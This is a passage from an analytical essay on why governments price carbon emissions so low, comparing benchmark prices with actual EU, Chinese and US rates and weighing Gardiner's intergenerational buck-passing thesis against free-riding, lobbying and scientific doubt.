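A low price on emissions does not show whom a government is neglecting. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tonne of CO2 does $200 of harm worldwide, one country bears 10 per cent of it, and a quarter of that share falls on citizens now alive. A government has reason to prevent a tonne whenever doing so costs less than the harm it cares about, so the price it sets should equal that harm.

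| Whose harm the government counts | Calculation | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Living citizens only | $200 × 10% × 25% | $5 |
| Living and future citizens equally | $200 × 10% | $20 |
| Everyone in the world, living and future, equally | $200 | $200 |

A government that gives its country's future citizens the same weight as present ones would price emissions only $15 higher than one that ignores them. The much larger step to $200 comes from counting harm to foreigners. Most of the benefit of any one country's cuts goes abroad, which is also why states free-ride on each other's cuts.

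Prices between the benchmarks are ambiguous. Let w be the weight a government gives its own future citizens and v the weight it gives foreigners, where 1 means the same weight as a living citizen. Then

price = 5 + 15w + 180v

A price of $20 is equally consistent with a government that fully counts its own future citizens and ignores foreigners (w = 1, v = 0) and with one that ignores its own future citizens and gives foreigners a twelfth of full weight (w = 0, v = 1/12). A government could also charge well above $20 without giving future people any weight. If a quarter of the harm abroad also falls on living people, a government that counted everyone now alive and nobody else would charge $50.

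### The European Union, China and the United States

Applying the benchmarks to real countries requires an estimate of each country's share of the harm. *Country-level social cost of carbon* (Ricke, Drouet and colleagues, 2018) puts the harm from a tonne at $417 worldwide, of which $48 falls on the United States and $24 on China, or about 12 and 6 per cent. These shares are rough, since the American figure ranged from $1 to $118. The table below assumes 10 per cent for the EU, which may be too high, as the same study found that northern Europe could gain from some warming. The benchmarks use the EPA's central estimate of $190 and again assume that a quarter of each country's harm falls on people alive today.

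The actual prices are for 2023 and come from the OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates 2025* (2025), converted at about $1.08 to the euro. They include fuel taxes but not subsidies. The EU figures exclude Germany and Austria, which also have their own systems.

| Dollars per tonne of CO2 | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: living citizens | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Benchmark: living and future citizens | 19 | 11 | 22 |
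| Benchmark: everyone | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Power stations: cost of one more tonne | 90 | 9 | 2 |
| Power stations: average cost | 88 | 0 | 2 |
| Industry: cost of one more tonne | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Industry: average cost | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Road transport | 223 | 85 | 64 |

Free allowances can make the cost of emitting one more tonne higher than the average cost per tonne. A steelworks that gets its allowances free still loses money by emitting, since it could have sold any it did not use. The benchmarks concern the cost of preventing one more tonne, so they are best compared with the cost of emitting one more. The average shows how much the government makes firms pay for their emissions. European industry received 78 per cent of its allowances free in 2023, and Chinese power stations received all of theirs.

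On these assumptions, European power stations pay nearly five times what the interests of present and future Europeans would justify. Self-interest would explain a price of $90 only if the EU, with about an eighteenth of the world's people, suffered almost half the world's climate damage. Even so, the price is less than half the estimated harm to everyone. It is also a noisy measure of anyone's values, because EU legislators limit the number of allowances and the market sets the price. In 2023 it ranged from about €66 to €97, while Europeans' concern for future generations presumably did not change as much.

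In China, emitting one more tonne from a power station costs close to the benchmark for present and future citizens, but the average cost is practically zero. China extended its trading system to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. According to the Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026), by researchers at Harvard and MIT, the official carbon price for steel that year was $75 higher in the EU than in China, but what firms paid differed by only about $35.

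American power stations and factories pay less for their emissions than a government would charge if it cared only about living Americans, so neglect of future people cannot by itself explain the low price. The United States is the only developed economy without a national carbon price, as Resources' *Without a Carbon Price, the United States Is an Island Alone* points out, so the $2 price comes mainly from schemes run by California and other states.

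Emissions from road fuel carry the highest price per tonne in all three places. In the EU that price exceeds even the benchmark for everyone. The OECD notes that governments may tax road fuel to raise revenue or to make drivers pay for accidents, congestion, noise and dirty air, so these high rates are weak evidence of concern for the climate.

### Effort that prices miss

Governments can cut emissions without charging for them. Black and colleagues list several methods for countries where voters will not accept higher fuel prices, including subsidies for clean technology, tradable performance standards, and "feebates", which charge buyers of dirty products and reward buyers of clean ones. The Inflation Reduction Act, the Biden administration's main climate law, relied on tax credits. The administration valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $190 when it assessed regulations,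 yet American power stations were paying about $2 a tonne. China was building more wind and solar power than any other country while giving its power stations free emission allowances.

The price therefore understates both countries' effort. Researchers could try to express every regulation and tax credit as a cost per tonne, but they would have to estimate how many wind farms and electric cars people would have bought anyway.

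Some European policies make the effort to cut emissions smaller than the carbon price suggests. The SteelOrbis article *European Commission* reports that 15 EU countries paid industry €6.9 billion in 2025 to compensate for carbon costs in its electricity bills. In November 2026, the Czech newsletter Dekarbo update's *Průmysl dostane více emisních povolenek zdarma* reported a provisional EU deal to give industry about 121 million more free allowances by 2030. Firms could still profit by emitting less, but taxpayers would forgo the revenue from selling those allowances.

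### Benefits to the living

Much climate action also helps people who are alive now. Coal smoke, for example, kills people near the power station within years. Black and colleagues estimate that if every government raised fuel prices to cover the full cost of supply and environmental harm, 1.1 million fewer people would die of air pollution in 2035, and CO2 emissions would be 46 per cent lower than otherwise.

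Clean energy also makes a country less dependent on imported fuel, a benefit that the Global Climate Policy Project says the war in Iran has made more obvious. When the World Bank published its latest carbon pricing figures, its managing director, Paschal Donohoe, recommended carbon pricing as a way for countries to choose their own energy mix, encourage innovation and raise money for development. A finance minister could accept all of these reasons without considering the people who will be alive in 2100.

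These benefits raise the lowest benchmark. Suppose that in the illustrative country, burning enough coal to emit a tonne of CO2 also does $30 of damage to the health of living citizens. A government that cared only about them would charge $35 for that coal, not $5. Because that price is above $20, an observer who looked only at climate damage might credit the government with concern for future generations or foreigners. Some of Europe's apparent generosity may likewise reflect concern for the health of its own living citizens.

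The same reasoning makes the low emissions prices in the United States and China harder to blame on indifference to future people, because those prices fall even further short of what would benefit living citizens. Fuel subsidies are the clearest example. Black and colleagues estimate that abolishing the $725 billion of explicit subsidies would prevent 70,000 deaths from air pollution a year and raise revenue worth 0.6 per cent of world output. Governments keep the subsidies even though living people would benefit from ending them, and the same obstacles probably hold back action for future generations.

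### Choosing a discount rate to judge by

The benchmarks are supposed to test how much weight governments give future people, but they also depend on a judgement about that weight. Using a discount rate of 7 per cent, the first Trump administration put the harm to Americans at about $1 a tonne, which makes the $2 that American power stations pay more than enough. But a rate that high excludes most of the harm to future people. A government that gave them almost no weight could use such a rate and conclude that it had done its duty.

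Governments' own commitments suggest a fairer test. Nothing in the 1992 climate convention implies that people count for less because they are born later. On that reading, ρ should be close to zero, though the discount rate could still reflect the expectation that later people will be richer. The convention does not specify how much richer they will be or how much that matters, so no single rate follows from it. At the EPA's three rates, the world's average charge of $6 through carbon taxes and trading is between 2 and 5 per cent of the harm.

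## How each generation passes costs to the next

Governments have promised too little and priced emissions too low to protect the people they say they have a duty to protect. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, traced much of this failure to the fact that generations live one after another, so each can harm later generations that cannot retaliate. His 2011 book with the same main title develops this argument about buck-passing between generations, which means taking a benefit now and leaving most of the burden to people who live later.

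### The pure intergenerational problem

Gardiner starts from a simplified case in which generations do not overlap and each cares only about what happens in its own time.

1. Almost every generation prefers the outcome in which all generations restrict their pollution to the outcome in which none do.
2. When its turn comes, each generation does better for itself by polluting, whatever the others do.

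Suppose a generation gains 1 by polluting, and the next generation loses 3 as a result. The table shows how four generations fare, leaving out the harm that the fourth generation's pollution would do to a fifth.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All restrain themselves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All pollute | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Only the first restrains itself | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
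| Only the first pollutes | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The second, third and fourth generations each get −2 if everyone pollutes and 0 if nobody does, so they want everyone to hold back. The first generation has no predecessor to harm it, so it gets 1 if everyone pollutes and 0 if nobody does. It therefore has no self-interested reason to hold back.

Later generations have no such reason either, once they are in power. If the second generation has polluted, the third has already lost 3, and it ends up with −2 if it pollutes or −3 if it holds back. If the second has held back, the third ends up with 1 if it pollutes or 0 if it holds back. Polluting adds 1 in both cases. If the first generation holds back out of kindness, it only passes the advantage it gave up to the second, as the third row shows.

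People in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma also do badly by each pursuing their own interest, but they can find ways to cooperate. Two towns that dump sewage in the same lake would both prefer a clean lake, though each saves money by dumping. They can agree on fines, or one can threaten to resume dumping next year if the other cheats. The second generation cannot fine the first, which is dead, or offer to behave well in return for good behaviour. It could punish only its successors, who have done nothing to it. Gardiner points out that generations that never coexist cannot create a means of enforcement, as towns or countries can.

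The harm may also accumulate. In a later version of the model, in *We Never Had Paris* (Gardiner 2026), each generation harms all of its successors. If everyone pollutes and each act lowers every later generation's payoff by 3, the four generations end up with 1, −2, −5 and −8.

These results depend on how much each generation cares about the next. In the four-generation table, a generation would stop polluting if it gave its successor's losses more than a third of the weight it gave its own gains, because a loss of 3 would then outweigh a gain of 1. The arithmetic shows what follows if the duty to later people binds too weakly, but it can't show whether the duty binds real people that weakly.

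Real generations also overlap. Young people can vote, argue with their parents and eventually decide how generous state pensions should be. Gardiner accepts that overlap complicates the problem but does not think it solves it, since much of the harm comes after any overlap ends. Even among people now alive, exposure to harm depends heavily on age. Thiery and colleagues, whom Gardiner cites, estimated in 2021 that children under ten in 2020 would live through about four times as many extreme climate events if warming stopped at 1.5°C. The choice of climate policy makes little difference to how many such events people who were over 55 in 2020 will see.

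### Why people might act as if only the present mattered

Gardiner considers three reasons why a generation might behave like those in the model. People may be ruthless and care about nobody who comes later. They may be shallow and keep up habits of consumption that do not even make them happy. Or they may care a good deal about later people but live under institutions that take no account of this concern, such as markets and governments that face an election every three to five years.

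He thinks obliviousness matters most, though he says that whether people care enough is an empirical question. The survey in which 69 per cent of people said they would give 1 per cent of their income offers limited support for his view. If he is right, the duty might bind many citizens but have little effect on policy. If people are mostly ruthless, there would be little concern for better institutions to turn into policy.

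### The delay between emission and harm

Gardiner quotes the climate scientist David Archer, who estimated that between 17 and 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels would still be in the air after 1,000 years, and 7 per cent after 100,000. Ice sheets and deep oceans also respond slowly. According to Gardiner, the UN's scientific panel on climate change tentatively projects that 2°C of warming would raise sea levels by 2 to 6 metres over 2,000 years.

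Gardiner also wrote in 2006 that the warming of the time came mainly from earlier emissions and that at least another half a degree was already unavoidable. That estimate assumed that the amount of CO2 in the air would stay constant. Later research found that if people stopped adding CO2, its concentration would fall and temperatures would roughly level off. How long the harm lasts therefore matters more than how late it starts. People now alive will suffer more from their own emissions than the simplified model implies, which gives them a selfish reason to make some cuts.

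The delay also gives every generation an excuse. A minister in 2026 can truthfully say that earlier governments approved the power stations and motorways, that the CO2 from them is still in the air, and that cuts now will do little for the voters who have to pay for them. Her successor in 2050 will be able to say the same about her. Each postponement makes the excuse more accurate, because people will have built more things that run on fossil fuels, which will cost more to replace. Gardiner adds that a generation in desperate circumstances might even have a right, in self-defence, to burn fuel that harms later generations.

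The excuse is only partly true for recent governments. More than half of all the CO2 people have emitted by burning fossil fuels dates from after 1990. The governments that signed the 1992 climate convention and their successors set much of the present course themselves.

### Moral corruption

People who felt no duty to later generations could pass costs on to them openly. Those who accept the duty but do not want to fulfil it have a reason to favour arguments and token measures that hide the breach from themselves and others. Gardiner calls this moral corruption. He lists several forms, including complacency, unreasonable doubt and hypocrisy, and emphasises selective attention. For example, politicians who want to delay may dwell on scientific uncertainty or on calculations with a high discount rate, and say little about what scientists agree on. Choosing a rate of 7 per cent could be an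 example, although some economists defend it in good faith.

Gardiner suspects that scholars do something similar. In international relations, they usually describe climate change as a problem of countries free-riding on one another's emissions cuts. They often assume, without saying so, that each government looks after its citizens many generations into the future. Gardiner finds this assumption hard to take seriously and thinks it obscures who has the most to lose.

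Moral corruption can also produce what Gardiner calls shadow solutions, policies that leaders present as protection for the future but design to serve the narrower concerns of people with influence now. He imagines leaders who consider only citizens already alive. They might spend heavily on the armed forces, flood defences meant to last 40 years, and solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They would have less interest in deep emissions cuts, whose benefits last for centuries.

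He expects even such leaders to cut emissions more as the danger approaches. In his 2011 book he sketched very weak action from 1990 to 2009, modest action from 2010 to 2029 and more substantial cuts after that, though with greater effort going into adaptation, defence and geoengineering. The sketch fits events so far, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since both inaction and modest progress are consistent with it. The clearest evidence against it would be large, expensive cuts whose benefits came mostly after the people who paid for them had died.

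### The Paris Agreement as a shadow solution

*We Never Had Paris* applies this account to the Paris Agreement. Gardiner begins with what officials said about their own work. In 2001 governments rescued the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that gave rich countries binding targets, after the United States had withdrawn. The EU's environment commissioner said the negotiators could now "look our children in the eye". After the Paris talks in 2015, the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, used almost the same words about children and grandchildren. Gardiner had called Kyoto a dangerous illusion in 2004, and he thinks Paris is one too. He judges the agreement mainly by the standards he had proposed for Kyoto's successor, which were ambition, participation by all countries, compliance and fairness.

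On ambition, Gardiner objects to the chances of success that analysts treat as acceptable. Climate Action Tracker estimates the level of warming that the world has an even chance of staying below, while UNEP generally uses a 66 per cent chance. In 2024 the Tracker put expected warming at 2.7°C, with a 10 per cent chance of 3.6°C or more. Gardiner asks why future people should have to accept even odds, and complains that nobody at the talks had to defend them. UNEP's 2025 report gave more prominence to the level that the world has a 90 per cent chance of staying below, which is 3.3°C under current policies. In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, Gardiner welcomed this change as a major ethical improvement.

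He has a similar objection to scenarios that rely on removing huge amounts of CO2 from the air later, as UNEP's new path to 1.5°C does. The more removal a scenario assumes, the less people alive today have to cut emissions, and if the removal fails, later people bear the consequences. These are his most persuasive examples of buck-passing, because a reader who saw only the headline temperature would not notice that anyone had made a choice.

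He is less impressed than others that nearly every country joined. Almost all of them had also ratified the earlier treaties, and the new pledges kept much of the old division between rich countries that cut their emissions and poorer ones that could let theirs grow. Governments also measure their targets from different years, so the targets are hard to compare.

Gardiner criticises the global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement, because he thinks the agreement's rule against adversarial or punitive review prevents the stocktake from shaming anyone. That rule actually applies to the separate compliance committee. But his criticism still largely holds, because the stocktake assesses only collective progress and no government has to answer there for its own record.

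The first stocktake, in 2023, credited the UN process with much of the fall in projected warming, from 3.0–3.2°C in 2015 to 2.4–2.6°C in 2022. Gardiner replies that other causes may explain the fall. He cites UNEP's finding that emissions in 2019 were roughly what it had forecast ten years earlier, assuming no new policies after 2005. This is strong evidence that climate policy achieved little before 2019, but weaker evidence about the years since Paris, in which emissions have grown more slowly than before and evaluations have found that some policies reduce them.

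Rich countries have also disappointed people alive today. In 2024 they offered $300 billion a year in climate finance, after poorer countries and an independent group of experts had called for about $1.3 trillion. Gardiner also fears that poorer groups will accept more fossil fuel production in return for a larger share of the profits, harming people not yet born. He offers only tentative examples, such as support for new oil drilling among some marginalised communities in Alaska.

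Officials clearly praised the agreement far beyond its results, but their motives are less clear. Keohane and Oppenheimer, whom Gardiner quotes, give a simpler explanation for why so many governments signed: joining required little of them and was good for their reputations, while staying out would have looked bad. Governments could treat living foreigners in the same way. Free-riding among the living would therefore also be expected to produce a weak treaty, so we cannot tell from the treaty's weakness alone how much of the failure comes from neglect of future people.

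### Replies to "We Never Had Paris"

Four commentaries accompanied the paper. None of them defends the Paris Agreement as adequate, and they disagree mainly about what its failure shows.

In *We never had Paris*, Schmidtz and Shahar (2026) object to Gardiner's comparison of climate change to a perfect storm. The phrase suggests that countries would have cooperated but for a freak combination of bad luck, whereas they think such failures are normal and predictable in diplomacy. Gardiner answers that he no longer calls the combination unusual. He regards buck-passing as a permanent temptation and expects it in other areas, including nuclear waste, soil erosion, financial deregulation and artificial intelligence. His answer does not settle how much of the failure on climate is due to passing costs between generations. If diplomats often fail at difficult problems that harm only the living, some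 of that failure would probably have happened even if nobody had been able to pass costs to the unborn.

Fritsch (2026), in *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, thinks Gardiner's account is incomplete without the power of companies over governments that depend on them for jobs, taxes and investment. He also discusses an objection from another philosopher, Darrel Moellendorf, who argues that cheap renewable energy has removed the conflict between generations because cutting emissions no longer costs the living more. Fritsch replies that investors look for profit rather than cheap energy, and that fossil fuels are still more profitable. If Moellendorf is right, the living no longer have to make a sacrifice, and continued emissions are weaker evidence of how strongly their duty binds them. Gardiner accepts that his account is not a sufficient explanation, but warns against blaming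 everything on capitalism. The planned economies of the Soviet bloc also treated the environment badly, and states own some of today's largest fossil fuel companies.

The reply most relevant to duty is *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, in which Hourdequin (2026) thinks that some of what looks like corruption is moral ambivalence, where people are torn between values they sincerely hold. Parents who worry about the climate still travel to distant sports competitions because they also want to support their children's interests. Lecturers describe the crisis and tell students that the students' generation will solve it, which lets the lecturers express concern without changing anything themselves. An ambivalent person may emit as much as a hypocrite but might respond to cheaper trains or a different school calendar.

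Hourdequin also worries that the diagnosis could be self-fulfilling. Some of her students accepted it and concluded that ethics has no place in climate policy and only self-interest can work. According to Gardiner, the fourth commentator, Michel Bourban, also thinks the agreement and the process behind it are morally flawed.

In its 2025 report, UNEP denied that inadequate action meant the agreement had failed, and pointed to lower projections of warming, net-zero pledges and the rapid spread of renewable energy. Gardiner compares this defence to that of a sports coach who promises to win everything, loses nearly every match and then claims credit for beating a few weak teams. He adds, correctly, that his theory predicts modest progress. But a sincere effort that has so far fallen short could also produce it, so the progress UNEP describes does not show whether the agreement is such an effort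 or a shadow solution.

### Letting future people pay

John Broome, an economist and moral philosopher at Oxford, argued in his 2012 book *Climate Matters* that if living people will not make sacrifices for the future, we could stop asking them to. He starts from the fact that emissions are wasteful as well as unjust. In the earlier example, polluters gain 1 and their successors lose 3. If the successors could pay the polluters 2 to stop, the polluters would gain 2 instead of 1, and the successors would lose 2 instead of 3.

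The living can pass the cost of clean energy to later generations by leaving them less of other things. Every year they invest part of their income in assets such as roads, factories and houses, which later people inherit. They could shift some of this investment to clean energy and go on consuming as much as before. Governments would borrow to pay for the change and to compensate those who lost by it, such as coal miners, and later taxpayers would service the debt. Later people would inherit more debt and fewer roads, but also a safer climate, and Broome thinks they would be better off overall. He and the economist Duncan Foley later proposed a World Climate Bank to organise the borrowing.

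Public debt does not itself move goods between generations, because the taxpayers who pay interest in 2080 and the bondholders who receive it will both be alive then. That generation as a whole loses the roads and factories that people today did not build because they kept up their own consumption.

Broome thinks it would be better, and more just, for the living to cut emissions at their own expense. But he would rather have cuts without sacrifice than no cuts, and many years of appeals for sacrifice had produced little.

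Broome's plan still needs some sense of duty. A wholly indifferent generation could spend its successors' inheritance and continue polluting too. In the example, it would take the 2, keep the 1 it gains from polluting, and leave the next generation 5 worse off. The plan suits people who will do right by future generations as long as they lose nothing by it, which is roughly how people under a weakly binding duty would behave.

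The law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach apply a similar idea to states in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). They argue that a climate treaty is feasible only if every state that joins believes joining will make it better off. They accept that rich countries may have duties to poor ones, but think a climate treaty is the wrong way to meet them. For example, if a cool, rich country had to spend 20 on cuts that brought it benefits of only 5, it would join only if others paid it at least 15, and the countries with most to gain from its cuts may be poor. Hourdequin cites Posner and Weisbach for the uncomfortable implication that poorer nations might have to pay richer ones to cut their emissions.

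Their principle also depends on what counts as a state's interest. If it includes the interests of citizens born in 2150, a treaty that serves every state might protect them. If it means whatever the present government wants, a treaty could satisfy every signatory and still leave the harm to later generations. Such a treaty would be one of the shadow solutions Gardiner describes.

### The charge of extortion

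Gardiner argues that passing costs to future generations sometimes amounts to extortion, and that policies designed to leave the living no worse off can encourage it. He compares this to a protection racket. A gangster who takes money from a shopkeeper in return for not burning down the shop may leave the shopkeeper better off than if it had burned, but the gangster had no right to burn it. The living likewise have no right to inflict severe climate damage, so they should not charge for stopping.

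Future people are worse placed than the shopkeeper because they cannot refuse the terms or make sure that the living keep their side of the bargain. The arrangement could also set a precedent, since a generation that expects payment for ending one harm has less reason to avoid starting another. One defence is that later people will probably be richer, so the payment would go from rich to poor. But severe warming could leave some of them poorer, and the people who inherit the debt may not be the ones the cuts save from flooding.

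Broome concedes much of this, since he already agrees that the living ought to pay. But he can reply that if the living refuse to make sacrifices, rejecting his plan on principle leaves future people with the damage, and they would presumably prefer the debt. Also, a gangster threatens harm in order to get paid, whereas people who drive to work would emit CO2 even if nobody offered them money to stop.

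The reply is strong if the living will not pay. But that is a political judgement, and a government that acted on it would give the living a reason to keep refusing. Gardiner instead proposes a global constitutional convention to design institutions that protect future generations. Its delegates would all be living people, and to succeed they would have to persuade other living people to give up some of their power over the future.

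## Free-riding, organised interests and doubt as rival explanations

Gardiner attributes much of the weakness of climate policy to the power of the living over future generations. But weak policy is evidence of a weak duty only if people who took the duty seriously would have done more. Free-riding, lobbying or doubt about the science may have stopped even people who did.

### Free-riding between states

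A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Suppose a tonne of CO2 does $200 of harm, ten equal countries share the harm equally, and each can prevent one tonne for $50. A country that acts alone spends $50 to save itself $20. If all ten act, each spends $50 and avoids $200 of harm, a net gain of $150. But any one of them would gain $180 if it spent nothing and the other nine still acted.

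Countries would have the same incentive to free-ride if all the harm from climate change came next year, so free-riding does not depend on how anyone feels about future generations. A government that merely free-rides ignores harm to foreigners but protects its own citizens, including those born in 2100, while a government with little sense of duty to the future neglects its own future citizens as well.

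Maggi and Staiger (2022), in *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, separate the two kinds of neglect in a formal model. (Greta is the activist Greta Thunberg, who accused world leaders in 2019 of leaving her generation to live with the consequences.) The model has M identical countries, and each generation lives for one period. B′(c) is what a country gains by emitting one more tonne when it already emits c. The damage that this tonne does to the people now living in one country is λ. A fraction ρ of the carbon in the air disappears with each generation, and β̂ is the weight that an impartial planner gives each generation relative to the one before. Leaving aside the possibility of a catastrophe, and assuming that the living do not care about their successors, emissions settle at the following levels:

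- if each country acts alone, B′(c) = λ
- if all countries sign a perfect treaty, B′(c) = Mλ
- if the planner decides, B′(c) = Mλ / (1 − β̂(1 − ρ))

The last formula adds up the harm to every later generation. Each generation inherits a share 1 − ρ of the carbon left to the one before, and the planner multiplies each successive generation's loss by a further β̂. If M is 10, λ is $5 and β̂(1 − ρ) is 0.75, the three results are $5, $50 and $200. These match the earlier benchmark prices for governments that count, respectively, only their own living citizens, everyone alive, and everyone living and future. The $200 of harm divides as follows.

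| Harm from one tonne | At home | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To people alive now | $5 | $45 | $50 |
| To future people | $15 | $135 | $150 |

Maggi and Staiger's perfect treaty is one that every country joins and none can break. Even this would raise the price only to $50, because the people who suffer the other $150 of harm take no part in the negotiations. Without a treaty, a government that cared about its own future citizens would charge $20. The largest share of the harm falls on future foreigners, and governments will count it only if they both cooperate with other countries and care about later generations. On these numbers, ending free-riding would therefore raise the price more than ending the neglect of future people at home, but either change alone would leave at least three-quarters of the harm out of the price.

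The two failures also differ in what they reveal about duty. Countries that fail to agree on a treaty are all worse off by their own standards, so their failure is little evidence of what they think they owe anyone. Failing to go beyond the treaty to protect later generations reveals more, because in the model that extra protection takes something from the living and gives it to their successors. If a perfect treaty existed, an observer could judge how strongly the duty bound its members by how far above $50 they set the price. Governments have never had such a treaty, so the observer has to guess how much of the shortfall it would have removed.

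Maggi and Staiger also consider a level of carbon at which civilisation would collapse. If every country would collapse at the same level, the generation that reaches it makes drastic cuts even without a treaty, since its own survival is at stake. That generation and all later ones then live much worse than earlier generations did. Large cuts late in the century would therefore be poor evidence that the duty had started to bind. If some countries are more fragile, others may let them collapse. The survival of the Maldives, for example, would depend on a treaty or on how much other countries wanted to avoid taking in refugees. Even a treaty might save fewer countries than the planner would.

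When Maggi and Staiger assume that people care about their descendants, a country has a new reason to delay cutting emissions if it expects the whole world to share the burden of a last-minute rescue. Even people who care about their descendants may therefore emit more than they would if their own country had to solve the problem alone.

### How much free-riding explains

Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage* reports a calculation that governments would take account of about 5 per cent of the total harm if they counted only the harm to their own countries. The world's average carbon price, through taxes and trading, is about 6 per cent of the median estimate of harm. Free-riding alone could therefore produce a price roughly as low as the actual one, although the match is partly luck because estimates of harm vary so widely.

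Free-riding explains less well which countries charge more for emissions. Ricke and colleagues, who made the 5 per cent calculation, estimate that India suffers 21 per cent of the world's harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide and Saudi Arabia about 11 per cent, while northern Europe gains from warming. If governments cared only about their own countries, India would charge a high price and Sweden almost nothing. Yet the European Union charges its power stations many times what American ones pay. This is only a rough test, because India is poor and has urgent uses for its money, and because Germany and France move from gaining to being among the biggest losers when Ricke and colleagues assume that warming slows growth for longer.

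Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, challenge the assumption that large economies lose by acting alone. Earlier studies mostly compared a country's output in years when it was warmer or cooler than usual. Bilal and Känzig looked at years when the whole world was warmer, because global temperature is more closely linked to storms, droughts and heatwaves than local temperature is. They found that an unexpected 1°C rise in global temperature reduces output per person in both the United States and the EU by more than 10 per cent when the effect peaks.

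They then calculated how much one tonne of CO2 costs each economy and compared this with the cost of cutting emissions by 2050.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic harm per tonne, older method | $22 | $28 |
| Domestic harm per tonne, new method | $226 | $216 |
| Share of economy worth decarbonising alone, older method | 30% | 32% |
| Share of economy worth decarbonising alone, new method | 86% | 84% |

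If the new figures are right, American governments that did little were neglecting their own country, and free-riding does not excuse most of the shortfall. The domestic harm includes losses to Americans not yet born, discounted at 2 per cent a year, so neglect of future people could be part of the explanation. But the margins of error are wide, and Bilal and Känzig advise caution. The estimates are also too recent to explain most past inaction. A finance minister in 2005 who believed the older figures would have expected their country to lose money by making deep emissions cuts alone.

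Using their cost figures, they also find that replacing fossil fuels in about 23 per cent of the economy would pay for itself even if warming did no harm. Neither free-riding nor indifference to future people would easily explain a failure to do that.

### Organised interests

Companies that produce coal, oil and gas would bear much of the cost of climate policy, while the benefits would be spread thinly over everyone else. Suppose a law costs five coal companies $1 billion and gives 100 million people $30 each. The total benefit is three times the cost, but each company stands to lose $200 million and can afford lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to a minister about $30. According to *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, producers either pass the cost on to consumers or lobby to prevent it. Owners of fossil fuel assets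 have "massive resources to delay and distract", according to *Global Climate Policy Beyond the Paris Agreement*.

If this conflict drives policy, climate laws should come and go with the balance of power inside a country, even when nothing has changed abroad. In Australia, for example, a Labor government began charging large emitters in 2012, and a conservative government repealed the charge two years later. American policy has swung similarly with each change of president. Weak duty alone would not explain such swings, unless voters' concern for posterity also rose and fell with every election.

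*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2018; journal version 2020) argues that domestic conflicts explain climate policy better than free-riding does. Drawing on quantitative data, archives and interviews with people close to the decisions, it finds little support for the usual free-riding explanation. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries were doing, and with or without a treaty to restrain free-riders. For example, the EU launched its emissions trading system in 2005, four years after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

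They also argue that the two explanations often fit the same events. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. The vote looks like a refusal to let other countries free-ride, but one of the resolution's two sponsors, Robert Byrd, represented West Virginia, a coal state, and would have had reason to oppose the treaty anyway.

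Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, object that Aklin and Mildenberger tested predictions that the standard theory does not make. The theory does not imply that countries will copy each other's cuts, or that they will do nothing without a treaty. In Maggi and Staiger's formulas, a country acting alone sets its emissions so that B′(c) = λ, where λ is the harm to its own people. Other countries' emissions do not appear in this equation, so the country chooses the same emissions whatever its neighbours do. It also makes some cuts without a treaty, because it takes λ into account.

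The objection is sound, so the EU's decision to go ahead without the Americans is compatible with free-riding. But the objection is not evidence that free-riding explains the record, which is the main point of Aklin and Mildenberger's reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). To choose between the theories, researchers need evidence from cases where the theories predict different outcomes.

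Legal Planet's *Our Mental Models of Climate Change* (2015) points out that the strongest opponents of climate action have also opposed other people's emissions cuts. A free-rider should welcome those cuts, since it shares the benefit and pays nothing. An oil exporter has good reason to oppose them, because cuts elsewhere reduce demand for its oil. Saudi Arabia has resisted strong texts at the annual climate talks for decades, although Ricke and colleagues estimate that it is among the countries with most to lose from warming.

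Studies of pledges and public opinion give mixed support to the idea that countries hold back because others do. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. Few wanted their country to cut its use of fossil fuels only if others did the same. But many supported economic sanctions against polluters, so they cared whether other countries did their part.

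*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* finds that for each tonne the United States pledged to cut, the rest of the world pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes. The paper suggests that American policy may encourage others to act. But if the United States produced an eighth of all emissions and every country independently pledged the same percentage cut, the ratio would be 7. The figures also measure pledges, which are much easier to make than cuts.

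The low American carbon price and the world's fuel subsidies are stronger evidence for domestic conflict. Both leave living citizens worse off, and neither free-riding nor indifference to future generations explains that.

Ordinary people, as well as companies, have opposed climate policies that threatened their interests. In 2018 the French government abandoned a planned rise in fuel taxes after weeks of protests by people who had no easy alternative to driving to work. Many of them objected that the tax fell on them and not on the rich, so they may still have cared about the future. But the protests are evidence against the idea that oil companies alone kept a willing public from acting.

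### Doubt

People who think a danger is imaginary have no reason to make sacrifices to prevent it, however much they care about future generations. If doubt explains inaction, we would expect people to have acted as the evidence grew stronger, and those who accepted the evidence to have acted much more than those who did not.

Scientists had a good idea of the danger before governments began negotiating. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Scientists were still unsure whether people had already caused noticeable warming, a question the UN's scientific panel on climate change addressed in successive reports.

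| Year of report | The panel's conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Natural variation could still explain most of the observed warming |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a human influence |
| 2001 | People have probably caused most of the recent warming (at least 66 per cent likely) |
| 2007 | The same, at least 90 per cent likely |
| 2013 | The same, at least 95 per cent likely |
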